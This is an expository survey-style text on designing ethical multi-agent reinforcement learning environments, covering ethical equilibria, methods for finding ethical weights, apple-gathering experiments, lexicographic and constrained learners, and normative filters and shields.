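All the guarantees so far concern a single learner. In the 2021 civility game, the other agent followed a fixed policy, so the learner could treat it as part of the environment. If both agents learn, the best policy for each depends on the other's current policy, which keeps changing. The designer then has to aim for a combination of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own, rather than for a single optimal policy.

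### Markov games and equilibria

A Markov game is an MDP with several agents. In each state, every agent chooses an action, and the next state and all the rewards depend on all their actions. A joint policy consists of one policy per agent. If all agents but one keep their policies fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary MDP, and an optimal policy in that MDP is a best response to the others.

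In a Nash equilibrium, every agent follows a best response to the others' policies, so no agent gains by changing its policy alone. A game can have several Nash equilibria with very different outcomes. An agent may have a dominant policy, which is a best response whatever the others do. If every agent has one, these policies form a dominant equilibrium, and each agent can find its policy without predicting what the others will do.

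Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, adapt their earlier definitions to this setting. An agent's policy is ethical if it reaches the highest normative return and the highest evaluative return available to that agent, given the other agents' policies. It is best-ethical, the counterpart of ethical-optimal, if it also yields the most individual reward among such policies. In an ethical equilibrium, every agent follows an ethical policy, so none can raise its own ethical return by changing only its own policy. In a best-ethical equilibrium, every agent follows a best-ethical policy.

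These definitions cover only changes made by one agent at a time. Suppose a fallen tree blocks a footpath and it takes two delivery robots to move it. A robot earns an ethical reward for lifting only when both are there. If both robots ignore the tree, neither can raise its ethical return alone, so they are in a best-ethical equilibrium even though the path is still blocked.

### Ethical rewards set by hand

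The sequential moral dilemmas in the 2020 paper already involved several learners. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues formally define them as Markov games in which an ethical joint policy exists but at least one Nash equilibrium is unethical. They add ethical rewards until no unethical joint policy is an equilibrium. This is a "structural" solution, a term from research on social dilemmas for solutions that change the rules of the game instead of relying on the agents' goodwill or strategy.

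For the two-agent civility game, they report these expected individual returns, with the left agent's return first:

| | Right agent ethical | Right agent unethical |
|---|---|---|
| Left agent ethical | 5.30, 5.30 | 4.37, 6.38 |
| Left agent unethical | 6.38, 4.37 | 5.45, 5.45 |

An agent earns 1.08 more points by being unethical, whatever the other agent does, so both end up unethical. Both agents also earn slightly more when both are unethical (5.45) than when both are ethical (5.30), unlike in many social dilemmas, where selfish behaviour leaves everybody worse off. Enlightened self-interest would therefore not lead them to act ethically.

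The paper requires that, whatever the other agents might do, each agent's worst return from being ethical must exceed its best return from being unethical, even if the others behave differently in the two cases. If the ethical rewards meet this condition, every Nash equilibrium is ethical. The designer needs only one inequality per agent, but it can demand larger rewards than any agent's gain from switching. In the table, the inequality compares 4.37 with 6.38, so the ethical rewards must make up 2.01 points, although no agent ever gains more than 1.08 by switching.

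Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set both the penalty and the bonus at 10, which satisfies the inequality, but did not look for the smallest sufficient values. They trained the agents 300 times, and the average trip took 3.68 steps without ethical rewards and 4.08 with them.

They also conclude that suitable penalties and bonuses can solve any sequential moral dilemma, which is too strong. Suppose one robot can avoid a flower bed only if a second robot leaves the pavement free, and no norm covers parking on the pavement. Both robots would act ethically if the second parked elsewhere, but it saves time by parking on the pavement, so the first drives over the flowers. No penalty changes this, because the first robot has no alternative and the second is never penalised.

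### Conditions for a common weight

In 2023, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues replaced the hand-set rewards with a computed ethical weight, the same for every agent. Their theorem has three conditions:

1. The game has finitely many states and actions.
2. An agent's ethical rewards depend only on the state and its own action. All agents get the same ethical reward for the same action, and no action brings both a penalty and a bonus.
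3. Every agent has a policy that reaches the highest normative and evaluative returns whatever the others do. Among ethical policies, it also earns the most individual reward, again whatever the others do.

The policies in the third condition form a "best-ethically-dominant equilibrium". According to the theorem, there is a positive weight w for which these policies also form a dominant equilibrium of the game in which each agent receives R0 + w × (RN + RE).

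The result follows from the single-agent theorem. If the policies of all agents but one are fixed, the remaining agent faces an ethical MDP in which its policy from the third condition is ethical-optimal, so that policy is optimal for any weight above some threshold. The other agents have finitely many deterministic joint policies, each of which gives one threshold, so any weight above the largest threshold across all agents and joint policies is enough. The published proof differs slightly, but it also considers only deterministic policies and relies on their number being finite.

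The third condition is much stronger than the single-agent assumption that an ethical policy exists. The fallen-tree example violates it, because going to the tree is the best ethical policy only if the other robot goes too. A robot that goes alone makes fewer deliveries and gains nothing. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also note that testing whether a Markov game has a dominant equilibrium is still an open problem, so designers have no general way to check the condition.

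### Two rounds of single-agent problems

Comparing an agent's policy with everything the other agents might do would take far too long, so the method breaks the game into single-agent problems twice. It assumes a stricter form of the third condition, under which each agent has exactly one best-ethically-dominant policy.

To find the ethical equilibrium, the designer:

1. chooses any joint policy, however poor;
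2. takes each agent in turn, fixes the others' policies, and solves the resulting MDP with the ethical reward ranked above the individual one;
3. combines the policies found in this way.

The choice in step 1 doesn't matter, because a dominant policy is the same against all opponents. To find the weight, the designer then:

1. takes each agent in turn and fixes the others at their ethical policies;
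2. runs the single-agent algorithm to find that agent's smallest sufficient weight;
3. uses the largest of these weights for everyone.

This weight calculation covers only the case in which the other agents act ethically. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore add the condition that any weight that makes the ethical equilibrium a Nash equilibrium must also make it a dominant one. This means that an agent must need the strongest incentive when everyone else already acts ethically. They are thinking of situations in which a few agents can do all that ethics requires. For example, when several people walk past a pond where a child is drowning, one rescuer is enough, so each person has a reason to keep walking if the others will help.

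An earlier workshop paper, *Building Multi-Agent Environments with Theoretical Guarantees on the Learning of Ethical Policies* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, 2022), applies the procedure to the civility game. The threshold is 0.7 for the right agent, as in the single-agent version, and 0.49 for the left agent. Binning the rubbish delays either agent by one step, but the left agent's destination is one cell further away, so its loss comes one step later and is multiplied once more by the discount factor of 0.7. This lowers its threshold in proportion, to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. With a common weight of 0.71, two independent Q-learners both learned to use the bin.

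### Apples and a donation box

The 2023 article tests the method on a variant of a well-known game in which agents gather apples. Two agents move on a four-by-three grid. Apples grow in three of the cells, and an empty one has a 5% chance of regrowing its apple at each step unless an agent is standing on it. Each agent needs ten apples to survive. When both step onto the same apple, the more efficient agent always gets it. The agents can also put apples into a shared donation box or take them out.

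| Kind of reward | Amount | When the agent receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | −1 | on each step with fewer than ten apples |
| Individual | +1 | for gathering an apple |
| Individual | −1 | for donating an apple |
| Normative | −1 | for trying to take a donation when it already has ten apples or more |
| Evaluative | +0.7 | for donating when it has more than ten apples and the box has room |

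An agent loses 1 point for donating an apple and gains 0.7w, so donating isn't worthwhile on its own unless the weight w is at least about 1.43. When the box had room for five apples, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues calculated that the more efficient agent needed a weight of 1.6 and the less efficient one 2.6, so they gave both 2.6. Computing a weight took about an hour, and training the agents took 24 hours for each version of the game.

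The agents learned with independent Q-learning, in which each agent treats the other as part of its environment. After 60,000 training episodes, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues ran the learned policies in 50 simulations of 400 steps. The Gini index in the last column measures inequality between the two agents, from 0 when they have the same number of apples to 1 when one has them all.

| Capacity of the box | Ethical weight | Less efficient agent's apples | More efficient agent's apples | Apples in the box | Runs in which both survive | Gini index |
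|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ethical rewards | – | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 40% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1 | 100% | 0.28 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5 | 100% | 0.18 |
| 15 | 1.9 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

The effect on survival is large and clear. The more efficient agent learned to donate once it had ten apples, and the less efficient agent learned to take donations until it had ten too. It also donated when it had apples to spare.

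The fall in inequality is less impressive because it comes from both agents losing apples to the box. The total number of apples stays between 41 and 44 throughout, but with the largest box, about 15 of them belong to neither agent. Compared with the smallest box, the less efficient agent has three fewer apples and the more efficient one has 13 fewer. Both agents already survived when the box held only one apple, but they keep filling larger boxes because they receive the evaluative reward for putting apples in whether or not anyone needs them.

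Another problem is that the size of the bonus matters, although Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues state that it doesn't and that a value such as 2.34 would lead to exactly the same ethical equilibria. An agent with ten apples can take one from the box and put it straight back. It receives a penalty of 1, then the bonus one step later. With a bonus of 0.7 and the discount factor of 0.8, the ethical return is −1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = −0.44, so an agent that maximises the ethical reward avoids doing this. With a bonus of 2.34, the return would be −1 + 0.8 × 2.34, or about 0.87, and the agent would do best to take out the same apple and donate it again and again.

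Their result on scale assumes that some policy reaches the highest normative and evaluative returns at once. Under the rules they describe, no policy always does, because when the box is full and the other agent leaves it alone, only an agent that breaks the norm can keep earning bonuses. The game therefore has the same flaw as the earlier private garden example and, strictly speaking, fails the theorem's third condition. The experiment still works because a bonus of 0.7 is too small to outweigh the violation.

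The agents also observe only a simplified state, in which each can tell whether it has no apples, one to nine, exactly ten or more than ten, but not how many the other has. This reduces the number of states from more than five million to 18,432, but the theorem assumes that each agent observes the full state. The experiment is evidence that the method can work despite such approximations, at least in a game this small.

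### One ethical equilibrium or only ethical equilibria

A guarantee that some equilibrium is ethical leaves open whether the agents will reach that one. Suppose two delivery robots share a street, and each either gives way to pedestrians or drives through. If both do the same, each has an individual return of 4. If only one gives way, it loses customers and earns 1, while the other earns 5. Giving way has an ethical return of 1. With an ethical weight of 2, the scores are as follows, with the first robot's score first:

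| | Second robot gives way | Second robot drives through |
|---|---|---|
| First robot gives way | 6, 6 | 3, 5 |
| First robot drives through | 5, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both give way, neither gains by driving through, because its score would fall from 6 to 5. If both drive through, neither gains by giving way, because its score would fall from 4 to 3. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, and only one of them is ethical. Which outcomes are stable depends on the weight:

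| Ethical weight | Nash equilibria without randomisation | Is giving way dominant? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Both drive through | No |
| From 1 to just under 3 | Both give way; both drive through | No |
| Exactly 3 | Both give way; both drive through | Yes, but it ties with driving through when the other robot drives through |
| Above 3 | Both give way | Yes |

This game meets all three conditions of the 2023 theorem, and a weight of 3 makes giving way dominant, consistent with the theorem. The two-round procedure would still return a threshold of 1, because it calculates each robot's weight assuming that the other gives way. The additional condition fails here because a robot needs the strongest incentive when the other drives through. Giving way then loses it 3 points, compared with 1 when the other also gives way.

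A designer who added a small margin to the computed threshold might choose a weight of 1.1. A robot would then benefit from giving way only if the other robot did so more than 95% of the time. Two Q-learners that start by acting at random each give way about half the time, so both are likely to learn to drive through. At a weight of 2, the break-even point is 50%, and above 3, giving way is better whatever the other robot does.

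The three papers prove different forms of the guarantee:

| Paper | What it guarantees | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Every Nash equilibrium is ethical | The hand-set rewards satisfy the worst-against-best inequality |
| 2022 workshop paper | Every Nash equilibrium is best-ethical | The weight is above one that makes the best-ethically-dominant equilibrium dominant |
| 2023 article | At least one dominant equilibrium is best-ethical | A best-ethically-dominant equilibrium exists and the weight is large enough |

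The 2022 and 2023 results differ less than they appear to. In the example, they differ only when the weight is exactly 3, where giving way is dominant but both robots driving through is still an equilibrium because of the tie. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues remove such ties by raising the weight slightly. Before the increase, the dominant ethical policy scores at least as well as any other policy, whatever the other agents do. Any increase makes it score strictly higher than every policy with a lower ethical return, so no agent can follow such a policy in a remaining equilibrium. The argument also applies to the games in the 2023 article, so a designer who sets the weight slightly above the one needed for dominance gets the stronger guarantee.

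In practice, it matters more whether the designer has found the weight for dominance or only the weight for a Nash equilibrium. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue informally that the two weights are the same for the apple game. They show the immediate rewards in one state, in which both agents have apples to spare and none are growing nearby. There, donating earns 0.7w − 1 and taking a donation earns −w, whatever the other agent does. But an agent's later rewards depend on the other agent, which can fill the box or get to the apples first. Recomputing the less efficient agent's weight against an opponent that never donates would be a more convincing check, but the article does not report this calculation.

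The Q-learners reached an ethical outcome with all three box sizes. However, the 50 simulations replay policies the agents had already learned, so they measure the effect of chance in the game, not whether retraining would lead to the same equilibrium. The 300 training runs in the 2020 paper are better evidence on that question, though they used a simpler game with larger, hand-set rewards.

### The comparison with mechanism design

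The designer could also keep the rewards separate and let each agent rank them. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tried this in the apple game with a lexicographic version of Q-learning. When both agents put the ethical reward first, both survived and the box filled up, but the more efficient agent ended with about five fewer apples than under the weighted sum. When both put the individual reward first, only the more efficient agent survived.

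The authors prefer the weighted sum because they assume that the designer can't choose the agents' learning algorithms. This approach comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set the rules of an interaction so that self-interested participants bring about a desired result. A mechanism designer takes the participants' preferences as given and changes their incentives. Similarly, the designer here changes only the rewards, and a dominant equilibrium gives each agent a reason to act ethically that doesn't depend on trusting the others.

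They appeal to mechanism design again when they give all agents the same ethical weight, since they consider it unfair to reward some agents more than others for behaving ethically. The more efficient agent in the apple game therefore gets a larger weight than it needs. They note that giving the agents different weights would lead to the same equilibrium.

The comparison holds only if agents respond to the incentives. Bidders in an auction already want money, so a fine affects them whatever else they want. A learning agent is trained to pursue only what its reward measures. If the designer supplies the individual and ethical rewards as a single sum, the agent cannot rank the ethical part last. However, a robot's owner who can count deliveries could reconstruct the individual reward and train the robot on that instead.

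## Finding the weight with deep reinforcement learning

The apple game had to be small because Q-learning stores a separate estimate for every action in every state. The original gathering game uses a 16-by-32 grid, and with five agents it has more than 10⁶⁴ states. No computer could store a table of that size, and storing a convex hull for every state would take even more memory.

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which estimates returns in unfamiliar states from the agent's experience in similar ones. The Barcelona group knows of no deep learning method with Q-learning's guarantee of reaching an optimal policy given enough training. In *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) therefore accept that the environments they design may not produce perfectly ethical agents,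 and they rely on experiments instead of a guarantee.

### A reference policy trained at a high weight

The method first appeared in *An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024), by Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. They train a reference policy, a joint policy in which all agents behave ethically. They then look for the smallest weight at which agents trained on the weighted sum match this policy.

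To obtain the reference policy, the designers trained five agents at an ethical weight of 10, which they assumed to be more than enough. Each agent saw only the nine-by-nine square of cells around it. The designers also trained the agents without ethical rewards and calculated, for each agent, the weight at which the two learned policies score the same. One efficient agent had an individual return of −164.65 and an ethical return of 15.33 at a weight of 10, against −125.33 and −0.28 without ethical rewards. Its scores are equal at a weight of 39.32/15.61, or about 2.5. No other agent needed a higher weight, so the designers added a small margin and trained the agents at 2.6. All five then survived in every one of 1,000 simulations, and none took an apple it didn't need from the donation box. Without ethical rewards, no simulation ended with all five alive.

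The policy trained with a weight of 2.6 did better than the reference policy, which was trained with a weight of 10. Every agent had a higher individual return, and the total ethical return was slightly higher, at 37.4 against 36.7. Very large rewards can make deep learning unstable, which is one of the group's reasons for wanting a small weight and also a reason not to use a policy trained at a large weight as the standard.

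The calculation has another weakness. It compares two joint policies, but an equilibrium depends on what one agent can gain by changing its policy alone. In the earlier example of two robots on a street, each robot earns the same individual return whether both give way or both drive through, so the calculated weight is zero. But if the weight is below 1, a robot gains by driving through while the other gives way. Training at the calculated weight would show that it is too low, but the algorithm would then have to raise it in small fixed steps.

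### A lexicographic learner and a binary search

In *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (2025), Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues replace both parts of the procedure. They train the reference policy with a new algorithm, MALPPO, rather than guessing a high weight for it. MALPPO puts the ethical reward first and the individual reward second.

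MALPPO builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard deep learning method. PPO trains one network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate returns, and it limits how much each update can change the policy. In MALPPO, the critic uses the observations of all agents during training, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own observations.

The algorithm enforces the ranking with Lagrange multipliers, as Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues explain in a workshop version, *Designing ethical environments using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025). A multiplier is a penalty factor that rises when the ethical return falls below the level already reached and shrinks when the return recovers, so it works like an ethical weight that adjusts automatically during training. In *Lexicographic Proximal Policy Optimization for Ethical Multi-Agent Learning*, Torquet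 Luna (2024) had already tested a version without a shared critic in a small gathering game. Her agents learned ethical policies similar to those produced by ordinary PPO.

Once the designer has the reference policy, a binary search called the Ethical Weight Finder looks for the weight:

1. Start with an interval from 0 to an upper limit that the designer expects to be sufficient.
2. Train the agents at the weight in the middle of the interval.
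3. Add up the ethical returns of all agents. If the total is within a tolerance τ of the reference policy's total, accept the weight and make it the new upper end of the interval. Otherwise, make it the new lower end.
4. Repeat until the interval is no wider than a chosen precision ε, then return its upper end.

Each test requires a full training run, so the number of tests determines how much computation the search takes. For an interval from 0 to 10 and a precision of 0.2, the search needs six tests. An upper limit of 100 would add only three more, so the designer can guess high.

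Unlike calculating the weight from a complete model, training the agents at each weight lets them learn with the same limited view they will have when deployed. In the earlier example of a van that hides a pedestrian, robots trained with the van blocking their view would keep driving past at any weight below 10, and a search with a small enough tolerance would reject those weights.

### Five agents and forty apples

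Mayoral-Macau and colleagues tested the method on the large gathering game with five agents and episodes of 500 steps. An agent needs 40 apples to survive, and the donation box holds 15. Efficient agents succeed in 85% of their attempts to gather an apple, and inefficient agents in 15%. The rewards are the same as in the small game, including a penalty of one point for each step below the survival threshold and ethical rewards of 0.7 for donating and −1 for taking a donation without needing it.

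They designed one environment with two efficient agents and another with four, using a tolerance of 4 in both. The final intervals imply the following test results:

| Weight tested | Two efficient agents | Four efficient agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | accepted | accepted |
| 2.5 | accepted | accepted |
| 1.25 | rejected | rejected |
| 1.875 | rejected | accepted |
| 2.1875 | rejected | not tested |
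| 2.34375 | rejected | not tested |
| 1.5625 | not tested | rejected |
| 1.71875 | not tested | accepted |

The search therefore returned a weight of 2.5 with two efficient agents and about 1.72 with four. It rejected 1.25 because, as in the small game, the bonus for donating doesn't make up for the lost apple when the weight is below about 1.43. Donating also takes a step that the agent could have used to move towards another apple, which may be why the search rejected 1.5625 as well.

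The tolerance may explain some of the difference between the two weights. The reference policy has a total ethical return of about 40 with two efficient agents and 29 with four, so a tolerance of 4 allows a shortfall of 10% in the first environment and 14% in the second.

Designing each environment took seven training runs, one for the reference policy and six for the search. A search run needed 70 million steps on average. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues give a total of 420 million steps per environment. This equals six search runs, so it seems to omit the 80 million steps they report for MALPPO.

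They then trained new agents in the finished environments with independent PPO, in which each agent has its own networks and no shared critic. All five agents survived in 100% of runs with two efficient agents and in 98% with four. For agents trained without ethical rewards, the figures were 10% and 66%.

The ethical rewards thus made a large difference, especially where only two agents could gather apples reliably. But the 66% is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that inefficient agents cannot survive in these environments without help, since with four efficient agents, the fifth usually survived even when the others had no incentive to donate.

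### What the total ethical return hides

The agents trained in the finished environments matched the reference policy closely on total ethical return. With two efficient agents, the totals were 37.8 for the new agents and 40.2 for the reference policy. With four, they were 29.25 and 29.05. The averages for each type of agent show a less even picture:

| Environment | Type of agent | Ethical return, reference | Ethical return, new agents | Individual return, reference | Individual return, new agents |
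|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two efficient | Efficient | 17.6 | 17.9 | 26.3 | 26.7 |
| Two efficient | Inefficient | 1.7 | 0.6 | −7.8 | −9.8 |
| Four efficient | Efficient | 7.1 | 7.3 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
| Four efficient | Inefficient | 0.8 | 0.0 | −7.9 | −18.1 |

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues write that the new agents achieved better individual returns than the reference policy, but on average only the efficient agents did. They gathered more apples in the same time and left fewer for the others. In both environments, the five agents' combined individual return was lower than under the reference policy.

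The inefficient agent in the last row did worst. Its individual return fell from −7.9 to −18.1, although the total ethical return differed from the reference by only 0.2. Since it still survived in almost every run, it probably reached 40 apples much later. Neither the survival rate nor the ethical reward reflects that delay, because agents earn the ethical reward for donating, no matter how long the recipient has been short of apples.

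The same test could miss violations. Suppose one agent takes 13 apples it doesn't need from the box, and the others replace them with 13 extra donations. Without discounting, the total ethical return changes by 13 × (−1 + 0.7) = −3.9, which is within the tolerance of 4. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues report that their agents took donations only when they were short of apples, so this doesn't seem to have happened, but the search would not have prevented it. A designer could add a limit on the number of violations to the test, since violations were already counted in the 2024 experiments, and could compare each agent's returns separately.

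### When a test gives the wrong answer

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues prove very little about the search. They assume that a weight of 0 fails, a weight of 10 passes, a single threshold lies between them, and every test gives the right result. Under these assumptions, six tests locate the threshold to within 0.2. The algorithm never trains agents at a weight of 10, so if every test failed, it would return 10 without having tested it.

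For one agent that sees the full state of a finite environment, the single threshold follows from the existence theorem. With several agents, under the same conditions, an ethical equilibrium that is stable at one weight remains stable at higher weights. However, other equilibria may exist, and the test result depends on which one the agents learn.

For example, suppose the two robots on the street start by giving way half the time, then settle on whichever behaviour is better against that. They learn to give way at any weight above 2. A search from 0 to 10 with a precision of 0.2 would return about 2.03, which lies between the threshold of 1 for an ethical equilibrium and the threshold of 3 for a dominant one. If another company trained robots that began by giving way only a quarter of the time, they would need a weight above 2.5, so at 2.03 they would learn to drive through.

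The method is meant for environments that outsiders will use, with learning algorithms the designer doesn't know. The final experiment used a different algorithm from the search for the weight, and the agents still learned to donate. But both algorithms are versions of PPO, so the result is only weak evidence that agents would do the same with algorithms that explore or update their policies very differently.

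A test can also fail at a sufficient weight because the training run went badly. The search never returns to a weight it has rejected, so early mistakes raise the final weight the most. If the run at 5 had failed by chance, the search would have continued between 5 and 10 and returned at least 5.16, three times the weight it found with four efficient agents. That search had to accept four weights, so if one run in ten failed by chance, at least one of those four tests would go wrong 34% of the time. The designer could train three times at each weight and accept it if any run passed, but this would triple the number of training runs and might accept a weight that works only sometimes.

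Mayoral-Macau and colleagues found that weights of 5 and above reduced the individual return and barely improved the ethical return. In the exact theory for a single agent, raising the weight above the threshold does not change the optimal policies. The lower individual return therefore suggests that training was less successful at large weights, or that the agents accepted at lower weights were still giving up some ethical return to collect more apples, as the tolerance allows. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

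They also don't measure how close the learned policies are to an equilibrium. The 2024 paper defines an approximate ethical equilibrium, in which no agent can raise its ethical return by more than a small amount by changing its policy alone. A designer could estimate that amount by retraining one agent while keeping the others' policies fixed. Without such a check, a result that looks stable may only mean that the learning algorithm has stopped finding improvements.

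All the evidence comes from versions of one game. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues want to try others, but they write that multi-agent environments with ethical objectives must be built first. They suggest adapting a game about cleaning. They also say the method could combine a task with any second objective, such as safety. IIIA-CSIC's *Ethics* publication list includes a 2025 workshop paper on this idea by Mayoral-Macau and others, *Safety embedding*, which uses lexicographic deep reinforcement learning to design safe environments.

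## Alternatives to a fixed weighted sum

All the methods so far produce an ethical weight, which the designer computes from a model or finds by training agents repeatedly. The weight is useful when other people choose the learning algorithm. A designer who controls the learner, or the actions available to it, doesn't need one. Some alternatives still put ethics strictly first, while others compromise between ethics and the task, or between conflicting moral theories.

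### Lexicographic learners

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* presents a version of Q-learning that ranks its rewards. The agent keeps a separate table of estimates for each reward. To choose an action, it does the following:

1. It keeps the actions whose estimate for the highest-ranked reward is within a small tolerance τ of the best one.
2. Among these, it keeps the actions within τ of the best for the next reward, and so on down the ranking.
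3. It picks at random from the actions that remain.

The agent also sometimes takes random actions, but less often as training goes on. When it updates its estimates for a lower-priority reward, it considers only future actions that pass the filters for the higher-priority ones.

Lexicographic ordering removes the problem of scale, so the designer doesn't need to know how much the agent could gain by misbehaving. In the opening example, a lexicographic agent would compare ethical returns first and choose policy C, which gives way everywhere, no matter how many points each delivery earned.

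The agent needs the tolerance τ because estimates learned from experience almost never tie exactly. The paper proves that the agent converges to the lexicographically best policy in a finite environment if it keeps trying every action and τ is smaller than the difference between the true values of any two actions. This presumably means the smallest nonzero difference, since the condition as written fails whenever two actions tie, and lower rewards matter only when there is a tie. The paper acknowledges that a designer can't generally know this number in advance. For any other τ, it proves that the return for the top reward eventually falls short of the maximum by at most τ/(1 − γ). With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the agent can lose up to 0.1, because it can give up 0.01 at every step.

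The tolerance also brings back the problem of the robot that chooses a speed a for passing a pedestrian, with an individual reward of a and an ethical reward of −a². A strict ranking makes this robot stop, which no weight can do. But a learner with tolerance τ accepts every speed for which a² is at most τ and picks the fastest. With τ = 0.01, it passes at a speed of 0.1, the same speed as with an ethical weight of 5.

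A thresholded learner goes further by counting a higher-priority reward only up to a set level, so the agent can pursue its other goals once that reward is high enough. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe earlier thresholded learners as heuristics without guarantees, because the Bellman equation does not apply to them. Some could not reach the goal. Tercan and Prabhu propose replacing them with the Lexicographic Projection Algorithm (LPA), which works with neural networks.

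### Four ranked learners and an obstacle

*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that LPA still needs thresholds matched to the scale of the rewards, and that finding them takes prior knowledge and repeated tuning. Its own method uses the gradient for each reward, which is the direction of adjustment to the neural network that raises that reward's return fastest. The method takes the gradient for the lowest-ranked reward and changes it as little as possible until, to a first approximation, following it no longer reduces any higher-ranked return. If no such direction exists, the method drops the lowest-ranked reward and tries again with the next one up.

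Each update also draws at random how many rewards to consider, counting from the top. This gives every level of the ranking an equal share of the training, and it turned out to be essential. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a square map to a goal behind an obstacle. It ranked staying on the map first, avoiding the obstacle second and reaching the goal third. After a million steps, the average returns over ten training runs were:

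| Learner | Staying on the map | Avoiding the obstacle | Reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPA | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| Lexicographic PPO | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| Qiu and colleagues' method without the random draw | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| Qiu and colleagues' full method | 98 | 0 | 427 |

All four learners ranked avoiding the obstacle above reaching the goal, yet three of them learned to drive through it. According to Qiu and colleagues, these three concentrated on the goal early in training and got stuck in a poor policy. Giving an algorithm the right priority order therefore doesn't ensure that the agent learns to follow it. The convergence theorem for the new method guarantees only a local or global optimum, and a local optimum can be a policy that drives through the obstacle.

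The last row raises another difficulty, because a strict ranking puts 100 above 98 and so places each of the three policies that hit the obstacle above the one that avoids it. Qiu and colleagues attribute the missing two points to leftover random exploration and count the task of staying on the map as completed. That is reasonable, but it amounts to applying a tolerance after the fact.

They also compared their method with an ordinary weighted sum on a simulated humanoid body, ranking staying upright first, moving forward second and saving effort third. Over five runs, their method earned 108 for moving forward, while the weighted sum earned 62, and it used less effort (16 versus 27). It earned 543 for staying upright, the top priority, while the weighted sum earned 571. This difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so the experiment shows a better gait but no gain in staying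 upright.

### Limits on violations

In a constrained MDP, the agent maximizes its individual return while keeping its ethical return at or above a limit. In the opening example, a limit of 10 leaves only policies C and E, and C makes more deliveries. A limit of 4 also allows B, the policy of giving way only at crossings, which no weighted sum selects.

If the robot may randomise, though, it can do better than B under that limit. Following A, which never gives way, on 60% of days and C on the rest gives the same ethical return of 4 and raises the individual return from 5 to 6.8. This solution corresponds to an ethical weight of exactly 0.8, at which A and C tie. Every mix of the two has the same weighted sum at that weight, so the limit is needed to determine the proportions.

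A constraint can lead to the same policy as a ranking if its limit equals the highest ethical return that any policy can reach. Only ethical policies then satisfy the constraint, and the best of them is ethical-optimal. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* calls a ranking "qualitatively different" from a constraint and notes that the two generally lead to different policies, which is true when the limit is chosen without regard to what is achievable. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) illustrates both cases with an agent that looks for a short path past an unsafe region. With a limit of zero on the part of the path inside the region, the constrained solution is the same as the lexicographic one, but with a looser limit the path cuts through the region.

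So a constraint can express a ranking, but the designer has to find the right limit first. A designer with a model can solve the MDP for the ethical reward alone and use the optimal value as the limit. Without a model, they need a separate training run, and the result will be slightly wrong. In the opening example, a limit of 9.9 lets the robot follow A on one day in a hundred, while no policy can meet a limit of 10.1. A limit of zero violations doesn't always work either. The robot that can leave its depot only by driving over a flower bed or blocking a wheelchair ramp would have no permitted policy, whereas a lexicographic learner would still choose the lesser violation.

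Even the exact limit covers only the states the agent can reach from its starting point. If somebody carried the robot to a street its policy never visits, the constraint would not restrict its behaviour there. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a ranking always has a deterministic policy that is best from every state, as an ordinary MDP does. A constrained MDP may have no such policy.

They trace the difference to an axiom of decision theory called independence. It requires that if someone prefers one option to another, mixing both with the same third option in the same proportion leaves the preference unchanged. A limit of 4 breaks this rule. The limit admits B and excludes A, so B is preferable. Now let the robot toss a coin each morning and follow C if it lands heads:

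| If the coin lands tails | Average individual return | Average ethical return |
|---|---|---|
| Follow A | 6 | 5 |
| Follow B | 3.5 | 7 |

Both mixtures meet the limit, so the one with A is now preferable. Because the limit applies to the average over both outcomes of the coin flip, it allows the robot to ignore pedestrians on some days if it would have been considerate under the other outcome. A designer who wants every pedestrian to be safe should not use a limit on the average, unless it is the strictest one possible.

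*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* tested three lexicographic learners against three constrained ones. On a grid with unsafe squares, where the agent moved in a random direction on about a tenth of its steps, two of the lexicographic learners were about as safe as the best constrained ones and earned more task reward. The third was the safest but earned no reward. At a simulated road junction with dense traffic, every algorithm caused about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, although all of them learned to earn more reward. The paper describes this as failing gracefully, since the lexicographic learners still improved on the second objective. This is worrying for an ethical agent, because a car that cannot learn to avoid collisions should not learn to reach its destination more effectively instead.

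### Filters and shields

None of these learners prevents violations during training, because each has to try an action to find out what penalty it brings. A normative supervisor instead checks each available action against a set of written norms and removes the forbidden ones before the agent chooses. The filter Neufeld added to the trained Pac-Man agent was a normative supervisor, and it prevented almost all of the remaining violations.

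A filter that looks only at the current action can let the agent reach a state where every available action breaks a norm. Suppose no norm forbids a delivery robot from entering a narrow alley, so the filter allows it. The alley is too narrow to turn round in, so at the far end the robot must either drive over a flower bed or push past a pedestrian, and both actions break a norm.

A shield avoids this by looking ahead. A designer with a model of the environment can build one as follows:

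1. Mark every state as safe.
2. Remove any state in which every action either breaks a norm or may lead to a state already removed.
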